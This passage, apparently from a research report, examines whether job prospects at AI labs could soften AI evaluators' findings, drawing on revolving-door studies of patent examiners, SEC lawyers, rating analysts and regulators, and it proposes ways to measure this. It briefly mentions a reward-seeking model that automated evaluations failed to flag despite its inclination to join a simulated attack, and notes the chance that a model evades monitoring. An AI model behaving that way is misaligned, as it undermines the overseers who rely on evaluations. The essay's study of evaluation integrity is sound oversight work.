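The ZIP code test looks at leniency towards prospective employers. An examiner seldom knows which firms will have vacancies when she wants to leave, but she may well know where she wants to live. If she hopes to move to Chicago, she has a reason to stay on good terms with any Chicago firm that might hire her. Tabakovic and Wollmann excluded applications from the firm that hired each examiner and found that at least half of the leniency extended to its close neighbours. For firms elsewhere in the same city, the difference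 was smaller, at 1 to 3.4 points, and one of the four estimates was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In their article for the Cato Institute, they call this somewhat stronger evidence than the main result because a personal attachment to one firm can't explain it.

This is also the best evidence so far that a hoped-for job can affect decisions about firms an examiner never joins. But all the examiners in the test did leave for a law firm, so it doesn't cover those who hoped to leave and stayed.

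The state of the economy is a useful test because an examiner's tastes don't affect it. But the comparison uses only about fifteen yearly figures, and firms may hire different kinds of examiners in a boom.

Examiners were also more lenient about the scope of the patents they granted to future employers. A strict examiner makes the applicant narrow a claim, the sentence that defines what the patent covers, by adding qualifying words. Examination added about 65 words to the shortest independent claim on average, but 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the filing firm later hired the examiner. These figures deserve less weight than the grant rates because the claims data contain errors that Tabakovic and Wollmann could not correct. They also report in their appendix that some of the estimates shrink when they limit the influence of extreme values.

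The citation result bears on whether the extra grants were mistakes. Later patents cite earlier ones they build on, so economists use citations as a rough measure of quality. If an examiner is more lenient towards a firm, the additional patents should be weaker and lower its average citations per patent. But the drop looks almost too large for this explanation. The additional patents would make up only about 11% to 15% of those granted to the later employer, so even if nobody cited them, the average should fall by no more than about 15%. The estimates are imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of that size. If the true drop was larger, something besides leniency must have contributed, such as a run of weaker applications from these firms.

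The study also found that patents from examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations overall than their colleagues' patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann cautiously suggest that these examiners made better decisions than their colleagues except where a future or prospective employer was involved. They say their results alone don't justify restricting where examiners may work, because a restriction could put off able recruits and the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder.

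Nor do they think the pattern requires an explicit deal, since a tacit understanding would produce the same data.

### Druyun, Boeing and the count of former officials

In defence, the evidence consists mostly of individual scandals and head counts. The case of Darleen Druyun, an Air Force procurement officer, is unusual because she admitted agreeing to pay Boeing more for tanker aircraft than she thought right. According to the prosecutors' account, published by the Department of Defense (2004), Boeing's chief financial officer, Michael Sears, continued job talks with her although he knew they created a conflict of interest. At the end of their meeting, the two discussed a major Air Force purchase in which Boeing was a subcontractor.

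Boeing (2004) said in April that it had dismissed Druyun and another executive the previous November, after an internal investigation, and had reported the matter to the authorities itself. When a court sentenced Druyun in October, Boeing (2004) said the statements in her sentencing papers came as "a total surprise". The company had an interest in saying so. If Boeing was telling the truth, investigators with access to its own records had found the conflict of interest but not the softened judgment, which came out only because Druyun confessed.

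The case shows that a hoped-for job can contribute to a costly decision, but one case is little evidence of how often this happens. The job's influence is also hard to separate from Druyun's other reasons for favouring Boeing, which had already hired her daughter and future son-in-law. The $565 million settlement doesn't measure the damage because, according to the Department of Justice, it also released Boeing from civil liability over a rocket launch programme and a NASA contract. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Tasia Scolinos, Director of Public Affairs* (2006) describes a separate investigation, into Boeing's possession of a competitor's information, as part of the same agreement.

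The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has tried to count the Pentagon officials who go to work for contractors. Its report *Defense Contracting* (2008) looked at 52 contractors and estimated that at least 422 former officials could have been working on contracts that their old agency, office or command was responsible for.

GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) found that in 2019 the 14 large contractors it examined employed 1,718 former senior and acquisition officials who had left the Pentagon since the start of 2014. Of these, 1,616 had worked in acquisition, for example as programme managers or contracting officers, and the other 102 were generals, admirals or senior civilians. The two reports cover different sets of companies, and the figure of 422 describes a narrower group, so they do not show whether moves from the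 Pentagon to contractors have become more frequent.

Over the same six years, 100,660 senior and acquisition officials left the Pentagon, so about 1.7% of them were working for one of the 14 companies in 2019. This figure excludes officials who went to other contractors and those who joined one of the 14 but left before 2019.

A better count still couldn't show bias, because it wouldn't include what the officials decided while in office. Suppose ten contracting officers from each of two offices join the same manufacturer. The count is ten for each office, even if one group had negotiated hard and the other had let the manufacturer overcharge. Finding that difference would require comparing the prices these officers agreed to with the prices other officers agreed to for similar goods.

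GAO's figures for individual companies are just as ambiguous. Northrop Grumman employed 289 of the former officials and had $4.8 billion in Pentagon contracts in 2019, or about 60 officials per billion dollars. Lockheed Martin employed 253 and had $13.4 billion, or about 19 per billion. Northrop's figures could suggest corruption because it hired so many officials for its size, but so could Lockheed's, because it won so much business for each official it hired. The simplest explanation for much of the variation is that officials go where their skills are useful. Most of the 1,718 worked for weapons makers, while McKesson and AmerisourceBergen, which distribute medicines, had ten or fewer each.

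Both the former officials working for contractors and their violations of post-employment rules are hard to count. Ten contractors that gave GAO their personnel data identified 816 former officials on their payrolls, but GAO found 1,149 at the same companies using Pentagon and tax records. The Pentagon's inspector general doesn't track the number of alleged or confirmed violations, so the fact that GAO mentions only a handful of reported violations by former Pentagon staff over the previous decade could mean either that violations are rare or that few come to light.

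### How close these settings are to AI evaluation

Patent examination is the closest match to AI evaluation, mainly because an examiner decides most cases herself, using specialist knowledge. A supervisor has to approve her work, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a rubber stamp, since supervisors are busy and sending work back slows their unit down. An AI evaluator who decides when to stop looking for a dangerous ability has similar freedom. A colleague may review her report, but probably won't repeat the days of testing behind it.

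Credit and stock analysts use judgment too, but their judgment is constantly checked. Bond and share prices reflect what thousands of investors think of the same company, and a forecast of quarterly earnings turns out right or wrong within months. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore doubt that results about rating analysts extend easily to government employees, whose work isn't subject to market discipline. There is no market price for the chance that a model will evade its monitoring, so AI evaluators seem closer to the examiners in this respect too.

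Citations, which accumulate over years, also provide a rough check on the quality of patent decisions. AI evaluations get a similar check when another team retests a model or when an accident exposes a weakness that an evaluator missed. But labs replace or change their models every few months, so a flaw that an evaluator played down may disappear before anyone else finds it, leaving no evidence that the evaluation was mistaken.

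Scale is the largest difference. Tabakovic and Wollmann had a million decisions, nearly all of which ended in a grant or an abandonment, and the patent office had assigned the applications to examiners more or less at random. METR lists 22 assessments in three and a half years. They cover different models and questions, and evaluators were not assigned to them at random. With so few cases, even a bias as large as the one among patent examiners would be very hard to detect, so the lack of such a finding for AI is not reassuring.

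AI evaluators also usually work in teams. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic, for example, and a member who wanted to soften a finding might have to get it past the other five. This helps when one person wants a job at the lab, but less so when several do. Public reports are another protection, because journalists, competitors and other evaluators may read a report on a frontier model closely, whereas few people look at an individual patent file.

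On the other hand, an AI evaluator's potential employer has more at stake than an examiner's. The law firms that hire examiners file applications for clients, and they lose a fee or some goodwill when an application is rejected. A lab is itself being assessed, and a bad finding could delay its product. In this respect, an evaluator is more like the credit and stock analysts who joined companies they had judged.

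AI evaluators also have fewer potential employers than patent examiners do. An examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to many others, in Washington or elsewhere, but there are only a handful of frontier labs. An evaluator who wants to work at a frontier lab might be happy at any of them. The ZIP code result suggests that she could then be somewhat lenient towards all of them, including labs that never hire her. Comparing her report on her later employer with her reports on other labs would understate the softening, because those reports would be too lenient as well.

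## Cases where future jobs went with equal or tougher scrutiny

Four studies of US finance suggest that people who later move to industry can be as strict as their colleagues before they leave, or stricter. Two examine people's work before they moved, which is the only kind of evidence that can show directly whether the prospect of a job made them more lenient. Of the other two, one counts moves between regulators and banks, and the other looks at firms after they hired a former regulator.

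### SEC lawyers who joined defence firms

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) takes companies to court for publishing false accounts. Many of its trial lawyers later join private law firms, including firms that defend companies against the SEC. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 such cases between 1990 and 2007. By 2011, 31% of them had joined a law firm, 58% were still at the SEC and 11% had gone elsewhere.

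The study measures conduct before the move. It gauges toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally. It does not use wins and losses because 93% of the cases settled, and a settlement can mean either that the prosecution was weak or that it was so strong the defendant gave in.

Lawyers who later joined law firms obtained higher damages than the others in cases where there were any, but their cases were about as likely to involve criminal proceedings or a charge against the chief executive. The differences were clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defend against the SEC, which deHaan and colleagues measured by counting each firm's appearances in their sample. Moving from the median employer to one at the 75th percentile, roughly from one appearance to two, went with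 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. If these lawyers had gone easy on defendants to please the defence bar, all three should have been lower.

However, the difference between one appearance and two is a weak basis for calling a firm a specialist, and the result for chief executives narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Ability could also explain the results, since better lawyers may get both tougher outcomes and better jobs. The results held when the study controlled for each lawyer's education, experience and predicted chance of leaving, but those are rough measures of ability.

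The results differ for lawyers based in Washington, who make up about 35% of the sample and have the most contact with senior officials. For them, a future job at a specialist defence firm went with fewer criminal proceedings than it did for lawyers elsewhere, though the other two outcomes showed no such difference. Damages were also lower when the firms defending a case employed more former SEC lawyers. Departing lawyers charged fewer chief executives in their last year, but the difference disappeared when deHaan and colleagues compared 15 lawyers' last-year cases with the same lawyers' earlier ones. The researchers tested five such situations against three outcomes each, and chance alone would probably make one or two of the fifteen results look significant. The Washington result is therefore only a hint of leniency.

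A more important gap for AI evaluators is that no lawyer in the sample joined a firm that had been on the other side of one of their cases. The study can therefore show how lawyers who later went into defence work treated defendants in general, but not how they treated a firm that was about to hire them. It also looks at cases only after the SEC had filed charges, so it would miss any leniency in deciding whom to charge.

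Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes"*, called the study creative but thought its limitations "too great to allow for meaningful conclusions". *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on the SEC's revolving door as inconclusive. Hayes's verdict may be a little severe, since the results are evidence against the claim that lawyers who later joined defence firms were generally lenient towards defendants.

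Former SEC lawyers may also get better results from the agency after they leave. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) examines cases where SEC staff sent a company questions about its filings. Companies that involved a former SEC lawyer had about 32% lower odds of amending the filing than those that involved other lawyers, and the effect came mainly from lawyers who had left recently. Old colleagues may have done them favours, or the lawyers may have known better what the staff would accept. The study covers their conduct after the move, so it isn't evidence of how strict they were while at the SEC.

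### Rating analysts who joined investment banks

Kempf's *The Job Rating Game* also measures conduct before the move, and it has a better yardstick. It covers 245 analysts at Moody's and 24,406 ratings of securitised products (bonds backed by pools of loans, such as mortgages) from 2000 to 2009. A separate team at Moody's monitors ratings after the first analyst has issued them, so Kempf could compare each initial rating with the rating three years later:

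inaccuracy = (1/N) × Σ |later rating − initial rating|

N is the number of securities of one type that an analyst rated in half a year, and the ratings run from 1 (the safest) to 21. If one of an analyst's three ratings stayed at 1, another went from 3 to 6 and the third went from 5 to 9, her inaccuracy would be (0 + 3 + 4)/3, or about 2.3 notches. The average inaccuracy in the sample was 2.69.

Investment banks strongly preferred accurate analysts. In any given period, about 7% of analysts were about to join a prestigious bank. An analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than others rating similar products at the same time was 5.5 percentage points more likely to be about to make that move. Accurate analysts weren't necessarily tough, because ratings that were too harsh also counted as errors. But many ratings of these products proved far too high, so an analyst who was generous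 to everyone would probably have scored badly on accuracy.

Banks could be picking the best analysts, in which case the prospect of a job might not have improved anyone's work. Kempf therefore looked for times when an analyst's chances of a bank job rose for reasons unrelated to the analyst's own ratings. A 2017 draft of *The Job Rating Game* uses 18 occasions when an investment bank began to underwrite a type of security that was new to it. Analysts who rated that type became about one notch more accurate relative to other analysts. The improvement came from those whose backgrounds made a move to banking likely.

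For the final article, Kempf estimated the effect of job prospects on accuracy using sudden changes in banks' demand for staff, and departures of colleagues who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other products. Both methods imply that accuracy improves by 38% to 44% when the chance of a bank job rises by one standard deviation. The second method assumes that a colleague's departure affects an analyst's ratings only through the analyst's own job prospects, which is hard to verify. Still, several different methods give results in the same direction, and this is the best evidence that the hope of a job can make an assessor more careful.

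According to a 2016 draft of *The Job Rating Game*, analysts who moved to banks were more accurate than their colleagues in general, but not on securities that their later employers had underwritten. At banks whose deals an analyst had recently rated, optimism improved the analyst's chances of being hired only about a quarter as much as accuracy did. Kempf treats such conflicts as a minor problem because they were rare. Of the 66 analysts who joined a prestigious bank, only 14 had rated its securities in their last year at Moody's. Her conclusion seems right for Moody's as a whole, but 14 people are too few to say much about how such analysts behave.

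From 2010 to 2012, after a new US law required rating agencies to disclose such moves and review the departing analysts' past ratings, analysts who moved no longer outperformed their colleagues. Kempf says the law may have weakened their incentive to do well, but banks issued so few of these securities in those years that a real difference in performance would have been hard to detect.

### Bank regulators and the firms that hire them

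*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) studies only how workers moved into and out of regulatory jobs. The researchers used about 34,000 online CVs to trace the careers of people who had worked for US banking regulators from 1988 to 2013. More regulators left for the private sector when the economy was doing well, and those with the most education left soonest. About 88% of the people who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later.

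Lucca and colleagues also compare these moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, in each state and year. More people left regulators during strict periods, and even more joined. If regulators earned bank jobs by being lenient, fewer should have left. The researchers think this fits a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which people join a regulator to learn complicated rules and then sell that knowledge to banks. The knowledge would be worth most to banks when enforcement is strict, so regulators would have little reason to be lenient but might favour needlessly complex rules, much as in Brezis's model.

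The data can't show which examiners were strict. Suppose an agency with 100 examiners normally loses five a year to banks and loses ten in a year of heavy enforcement. All ten could have been its most lenient examiners, whom the banks hired to deal with the stricter ones. Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve" and say it cannot rule out distortions at a finer level. They also cite a study by Agarwal and others that addresses this more directly. It found that more state regulators left for the private sector when they had given banks harsher ratings.

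In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster find that a financial firm's risk fell, by both market and balance-sheet measures, in the quarter after it hired a former regulator. Its risk-management activity also increased. The change was strongest when the hire came from a prudential regulator, which directly monitors how much risk firms take, and it did not appear at unregulated firms. The firms also paid former regulators a salary premium. Such hires are common; *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* notes that 31% of the 994 firms in the sample had at least one director or senior executive from a financial regulator.

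Firms took less risk after hiring a former regulator, which suggests that they wanted expertise. If they had mainly wanted protection from their supervisors, they might have taken more risk instead. But a firm that had already decided to become more cautious might also look for a former regulator. Under either explanation, the new executive could have been a strict or a lenient supervisor. Similarly, a lab could become safer after hiring an evaluator whose last report on it had been too favorable.

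### Why the results differ

In her 2017 draft, Kempf suggests that the studies disagree largely because they make different comparisons. Studies of how people judged the firm that later hired them tend to find leniency, while studies of the general performance of people who left for industry tend to find that they performed well.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose an analyst rates 100 securities and is off by an average of 2 notches on 95 of them, but by 4 notches on the 5 that her future employer sold. Her average error is 2.1 notches. If her colleagues average 2.7 notches on both groups, she is more accurate than they are overall but less accurate where she had a conflict of interest. The patent examiners in the previous section fit this pattern, since those who left were lenient towards their future employers but granted patents that earned more citations overall.

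| Judgments compared | Later employer's stake in them | Who could catch errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate credit ratings | It was the rated company | Investors | Softer towards the later employer |
| Stock analysts' reports | It was the company in the report | Anyone, often within months | Softer towards the later employer |
| Patent decisions | It represented the applicant | Later inventors, over many years | Softer towards the later employer |
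| SEC civil cases | None; no lawyer joined a firm they had faced | Hardly anyone, as no one knows the right penalty | Equal or tougher |
| Moody's ratings of securitised products, overall | Usually none | A separate team at Moody's | More accurate |
| Moody's ratings of the later employer's products | It sold the securities | The same team | No more accurate than colleagues' |

The employer's stake explains these results best. The Moody's ratings are the cleanest test, because the same analysts worked under the same monitoring and only the bank's stake differed. The analysts' advantage over their colleagues disappeared where the bank that later hired them had a stake.

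The SEC and patent results do not necessarily conflict, though in both cases the later employer was a law firm that represented clients before the agency. The patent study compared an examiner's decisions on applications from her later employer with her decisions on all others. The SEC study had no cases involving a lawyer's later employer, so it could not have found the same leniency even if SEC lawyers would have shown it in such cases.

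The chance that someone will expose an error explains less. Stock analysts were too optimistic about their future employers even though they knew that quarterly results would soon test their forecasts. But people may be rewarded for careful work only if errors are exposed. Moody's analysts could build a reputation for accuracy because a separate team kept correcting inaccurate ratings. The SEC lawyers don't quite fit this explanation, because nobody could say what the correct damages were. Perhaps a large award impresses law firms whether or not it was correct.

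The visibility of individuals' work explains the least about why the studies' findings differ, because it hardly varies between them. Court dockets name the SEC's lawyers, Moody's press releases name its analysts, and patent correspondence names the examiner. A future employer who knows who made a decision can notice a favour as easily as skill. What other employers can see may matter more. For example, a bank with no part in a deal could look up who had rated it and how accurate the rating had proved.

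None of these explanations deals with leniency shared by a whole office, and most of these studies can't detect it because they compare people with their colleagues or with others in the same profession. ProMarket reports that none of the SEC enforcement lawyers its author identified in 2015 left to represent shareholders who sue companies. The article suggests this may reflect "cultural capture", in which officials absorb the outlook of one side without anyone offering them anything. If that made every SEC lawyer somewhat more lenient, deHaan and colleagues would have found no difference between those who left and those who stayed.

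### What should push an AI evaluator towards rigour or leniency

Nobody has tested these explanations on AI evaluators, so the conditions that follow are inferences from other professions.

The prospect of a future job should make an evaluator more rigorous when the employer she hopes to join has no stake in her finding, such as a government institute, an insurer or a lab she is not assessing. It should make her more lenient when she hopes to join the lab she is assessing and the finding could harm it. Whether the employer has a stake is the condition with the most support, and it also makes AI a more worrying case than Moody's. Nearly four in five of the Moody's analysts who joined a prestigious bank had not rated its securities in their last year. There are so few frontier labs that an experienced evaluator may soon have worked on models from most of them, so judging a likely employer,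 which was the exception at Moody's, could be normal in AI evaluation. If so, Kempf's average result overstates how much good the prospect of a lab job does.

Rigour should also help an evaluator's job prospects more when other people can soon check her findings and potential employers learn whether they held up. That is more likely when she tests a model whose weights anyone can download than in an embedded assessment, which other outsiders can't repeat. The stock analysts' record suggests that the risk of exposure alone won't keep her rigorous if she wants to work for the lab she is evaluating.

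It probably also helps if other employers can see how good her work was. A competing lab or a government institute can judge her skill from a report that includes methods, transcripts and each person's contribution. If the report contains only a verdict and a list of names, her job prospects would depend most on the opinion of the staff she worked with at the assessed lab, who know both how able she is and how accommodating she was. This condition is more speculative, since the studies don't test it directly.

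The strength of the incentive should also depend on how likely the job is. In Kempf's model, extra effort improves an analyst's prospects most when her chance of being hired is about one in two, and less when the job is very unlikely or nearly certain. A lab that hardly ever hires evaluators gives them little reason to impress it. An evaluator who already expects an offer also has little reason to impress the lab, but she may soon be working with the people she is assessing. In their final year, the stock analysts became more optimistic about their later employers, and analysts leaving Moody's did worse on their later employers' securities. The evidence on the SEC lawyers' final year is mixed. So the hope of a lab job could keep an evaluator rigorous for years and soften her findings only once she is discussing a job.

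## What can be measured about AI evaluators

No published study appears to have tested whether AI evaluators soften their findings about labs they later join, or counted how many evaluators join labs. An evaluation organisation could start counting now from its own staff records. Testing for softened findings is much harder, mainly because there are few reports to compare.

### Counting moves to labs and elsewhere

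The measured rate of moves to AI labs depends on which people are included, which employers count as labs, how long people are tracked and what total the number of moves is divided by.

A study of evaluators' later jobs could include everyone who has worked at an evaluation organisation, or only the people who shaped its findings by choosing tests, scoring results or writing conclusions. The narrower group is better for studying conflicts of interest, since an office manager who joins OpenAI would not have judged its models. But identifying that group requires a record of who did what on each assessment, which a list of authors doesn't provide.

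A good count of evaluators' moves to AI labs would list employees, part-time advisers and board members separately. It would also separate moves to labs the evaluator had assessed from moves to other labs, because the latter raise fewer doubts about the evaluator's reports.

A count of staff who leave AI evaluators for labs should also cover moves to universities, other evaluators, government and start-ups. Without these, nobody could tell whether labs attract an unusually large share of the people who leave. The count should include arrivals from labs as well, partly because someone who has just left a lab may still have friends or shares there.

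Moves to labs should be counted over the same period for everyone, such as the 24 months after a person leaves the evaluator. Otherwise people who left four years ago will seem keener on lab jobs than those who left last spring, because they have had longer to take one. The time between a person's last assessment of a lab and her first day working there is also worth recording, since a simple total doesn't distinguish a gap of three months from a gap of three years.

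Movement from evaluators to labs can look large or small depending on the denominator. Suppose an institute averages 100 technical staff over three years, or 300 person-years, and 45 people leave in that time. Of these, 15 join labs, 9 go to universities, 8 to other evaluators and 7 elsewhere, and nobody can trace the other 6. The institute has lost 5 people to labs per 100 person-years, or about 5% of its staff a year. Among those who left, a third went to labs, or as many as 47% if all the untraced people did too. A critic could accurately quote the third, and the institute could accurately quote the 5%. If 30 people also arrived from labs in those three years, twice as many came from labs as went to them.

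At small organisations, the rate of moves to labs also varies a lot by chance. If three people move to labs in 100 person-years, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.6 to 8.8 per 100 person-years. Two such organisations would therefore have to differ greatly in departures before anyone could conclude that one has a higher underlying rate.

The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and Transluce do not appear to have published a count like this. The closest figure to a denominator is the UK institute's report that it has more than 100 technical staff. That is a minimum at one point in time, whereas a yearly rate needs an average over the year. It also includes people whose research doesn't involve assessing any particular lab.

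There is more public information about people who arrive from labs than about those who leave for them. In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, the AI Security Institute tells applicants that their colleagues will include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Publicising such arrivals helps an institute recruit, while an institute has little reason to publicise departures to labs. Public sources are therefore likely to make the flow look more one-sided than it is.

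Outsiders could try to count job moves using online CVs, as economists have done for bank regulators. They would miss people who don't keep a CV online or who describe their work vaguely. Even employers can lose track, as US defence contractors did with the former Pentagon officials they employed. An organisation would get better data, for very little money, by asking people where they are going when they leave and checking again two years later.

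### What a few public careers look like

Some job moves by senior people are well documented, and they show how much the definitions matter. Nothing about these moves suggests that anyone softened a finding.

Geoffrey Irving led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before he joined the UK institute, according to his *Why I joined AISI*. He describes what followed in *Reflections on AISI*. He joined the institute in December 2023, started work the following April and rose from research director to chief scientist. He then decided to leave for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. A count of job moves would record him as an arrival from a lab and then as a departure to a nonprofit, or perhaps not as a departure at all, because he planned to stay on as an adviser.

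Irving also says that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he would want to do fitted better inside a company. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on his "AI lab blinders". This is one person's recollection, but it illustrates how someone can bring a lab's assumptions into an outside job and can also lose them there, and a count of job moves would not show either.

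A copy of the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, but gives no next job for either. Anyone using such pages to track where people went would have to record many of them as "unknown".

Jade Leung was governance lead at OpenAI until 2023, when she left to become chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. She later also became the prime minister's AI adviser. On 23 September, the Cabinet Office announced her latest post, vice-chair of the institute, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

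Paul Christiano's career is harder to classify. He worked at OpenAI, where he helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and later at the US AI Safety Institute. The Italian site TecnoAndroid reported that in September 2026 OpenAI chose him for the board of the OpenAI Foundation and for its Safety and Security Committee, which can approve or block the release of new models. He has moved to a lab only if directors count as well as employees, and his new role is closer to oversight than to building models.

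A count of AI evaluators who take lab jobs depends on who is included, as Matt Clifford's case shows. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* describes him as having built much of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the UK institute. He later took a job at Anthropic and, because of it, gave up the chair of ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Nobody has alleged impropriety, and both ARIA and Anthropic say that his two roles stayed separate. He would appear in a count of everyone who helped to create the institute, but probably not in a count of people who tested models there.

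All of these people are prominent enough for their moves to make the news. A junior evaluator's new job rarely makes the news, so no one can estimate from cases like these how often evaluators make such moves.

### What labs, METR and the UK institute pay

The pay gap between a lab and an evaluation organisation gives a rough estimate of V in the earlier inequality, how much more a lab job would be worth to an evaluator. This gap can be measured fairly well because employers advertise salaries.

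The UK institute's red-team posting offered £65,000 to £145,000. Around the same year, Anthropic advertised an alignment research job in London at £250,000 to £270,000 plus equity. A later copy of the listing, Built In's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, gave £260,000 to £370,000. METR also pays much more than the UK institute, and has offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a research role that includes managing others, with more for exceptional researchers. METR (2026) advertised an infrastructure job in March at $285,548 to $428,581, and METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* listed pay of up to $579,000.

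| Employer and job | Advertised salary | On top of salary |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, red-team research, London | £65,000–£145,000 | Pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary |
| Built In listing for Anthropic, alignment research, London | £260,000–£370,000 | Equity and other benefits |
| METR, research with management | $250,000–$450,000 | Benefits, no equity |
| METR, infrastructure, Berkeley | $285,548–$428,581 | Benefits, no equity |
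| METR, application security, Berkeley | $328,000–$579,000 | Benefits, no equity |

In London, the lowest salary in Anthropic's later range is £115,000 above the highest salary at the institute. The institute's generous pension narrows the gap a little. The employer contribution is 28.97% of base salary and excludes the technical allowance that makes up the rest of the pay. At the top level, base salary is £74,605, so the contribution is worth about £21,600 a year and brings the package to about £167,000.

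Someone in the middle of the institute's range, at £110,000, would earn £205,000 a year more in a job in the middle of Anthropic's later range. Over four years, the difference is £820,000 before tax, pensions and equity. This comparison is on the high side in one respect, because not everyone at the institute could get such an offer. Other labs may pay more or less than Anthropic.

METR's researchers face a different choice. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and its salary ranges make that believable. An earlier METR posting offered $158,000 to $276,000. The bottom of the current research range is 58% higher and the top is 63% higher, though the jobs may not be quite the same.

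METR can't match the equity that labs offer, because a nonprofit has no shares to give. Equity can be a very large part of a lab's pay. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* gives figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic's stock compensation expense was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier. Awards it had already made would add another $26.8 billion in expenses over the following years, and most of them depend on the listing going ahead.

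These totals don't show what a new researcher would get. If $26.8 billion were split evenly among 5,000 people, an invented number, each would get about $5.4 million. The real distribution is surely very uneven, and someone who joins after the listing will in effect pay the market price for her shares. Still, an evaluator at METR who compared only salaries would see almost no financial gain in taking a lab job, and she could be underestimating that gain by millions of dollars.

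If labs reward rigour, a big pay gap gives evaluators more reason to be rigorous, so the gap alone doesn't show that they soften their findings. Everyone who left a lab for the UK institute moved to a lower-paying employer, probably knowingly. An organisation full of such people may be influenced less by money than the gap suggests, although their circumstances can change.

### A test for softened findings

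Researchers and campaigners have argued about evaluators' independence without measuring its effect on findings. Kalkar and colleagues, for example, warn that outside evaluation is open to capture because it relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Their argument about how institutions work is sound, but they do not estimate how lenient any report was.

A direct test would check whether an evaluator understated the dangers of her future employer's models more than those of other labs' models. It would need from each report an estimate that can be checked against later evidence, the names of the people responsible for that estimate, and the name of the lab. People who don't know who wrote the reports should extract the estimates, so that their suspicions can't affect the result.

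Let e be the amount by which a report understated a danger, that is, the level that later evidence showed minus the level in the report. The softening s is then

s = (e_hF − e_hO) − (e_cF − e_cO)

where h stands for the evaluator who later joined a lab, c for her colleagues, F for the lab she joined and O for all other labs. The colleagues should have assessed the same models as she did.

Suppose the estimates are success rates on a set of hacking tasks. The evaluator reported 20% for a model from her future employer, and later testing showed that it could reach 28%, so e_hF is 8 points. She underestimated other labs' models by 3 points. Her colleagues underestimated the future employer's model by 6 points and the other labs' models by 4. Then s = (8 − 3) − (6 − 4), or 3 points.

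Subtracting her error on other labs' models removes the effect of any general habit of underestimating models. Subtracting the colleagues' difference removes the effect of anything that made this lab's models hard for everybody to assess, such as restricted access. Without the colleagues, she would appear to have softened her finding by 5 points, even though 2 of those points reflect a difference that her colleagues also showed. The patent and credit-rating studies used similar comparisons.

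Each part of this test is hard to carry out. Evaluators mostly work in teams, so several people are responsible for the error in a report. If one of six authors later joins the lab, a researcher could count the report as one-sixth exposed, but that would be wrong if that author wrote the conclusion alone. To attribute errors to individuals, an evaluation organisation would have to record who chose the threshold, who scored unclear results and who drafted the summary.

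Later evidence can also make the original report look worse than it was, because testers get better at drawing out a model's abilities. After two years, nearly every old estimate will look too low. This doesn't distort comparisons between reports if every model is retested at the same age and with the same tools. But a lab may have withdrawn the model by then, and evidence from an embedded assessment may never have left the lab.

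An evaluation can also miss something important without anybody being lenient. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations didn't detect severe misalignment in it, although it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. The prospect of a future job can't bias an automated test. But if a human evaluator had reported the same reassuring result, a researcher who looked only at later evidence could have mistaken the limits of the method for leniency. This is one more reason to compare evaluators who used the same method on the same model.

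The hardest problem, which the formula above doesn't remove, is that a lab may hire someone because of her report. Suppose two unbiased evaluators assess a lab's models, and by chance one underestimates a danger and the other overestimates it. If the lab likes the milder report and hires its author, the data will show that the evaluator it hired was more lenient, even though the prospect of a job had no effect on her.

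A researcher could get around it by asking evaluators about their interest in lab jobs at the time of the assessment, before anyone knows the result, and then comparing those who wanted to work at the lab with those who didn't, whether or not the lab later hired them. But this relies on honest answers to a question that few organisations ask. Alternatively, a researcher could use changes in the labs' hiring that have nothing to do with any report, much as Kempf did with investment banks. If a lab doubled its safety team, evaluators' chances of a job there would rise whatever they had written. Such events will be rare because there are only a handful of labs, and something else will often change at the same time.

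Missing reports can also distort the comparison. According to Kalkar and colleagues, outside evaluations typically happen when a frontier company opts in, or when it commissions and pays for them. If a lab stops inviting organisations whose reports it dislikes, or refuses permission to publish, the harshest reports will be missing regardless of who wrote them, and any difference between later hires and their colleagues will look smaller than it was.

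METR's recent work could make labs easier to compare. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answered the same detailed questionnaire for METR's 2026 report on the risks of AI use inside companies. METR planned to repeat the exercise with any willing company. Repeated assessments of several labs at the same time, with the same questions, are much closer to what the test requires than 22 assessments with different scopes.

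### Why the test would probably miss a real effect

Even perfect records wouldn't solve the shortage of reports. When a researcher compares the averages of two groups, the smallest difference she can reliably detect is

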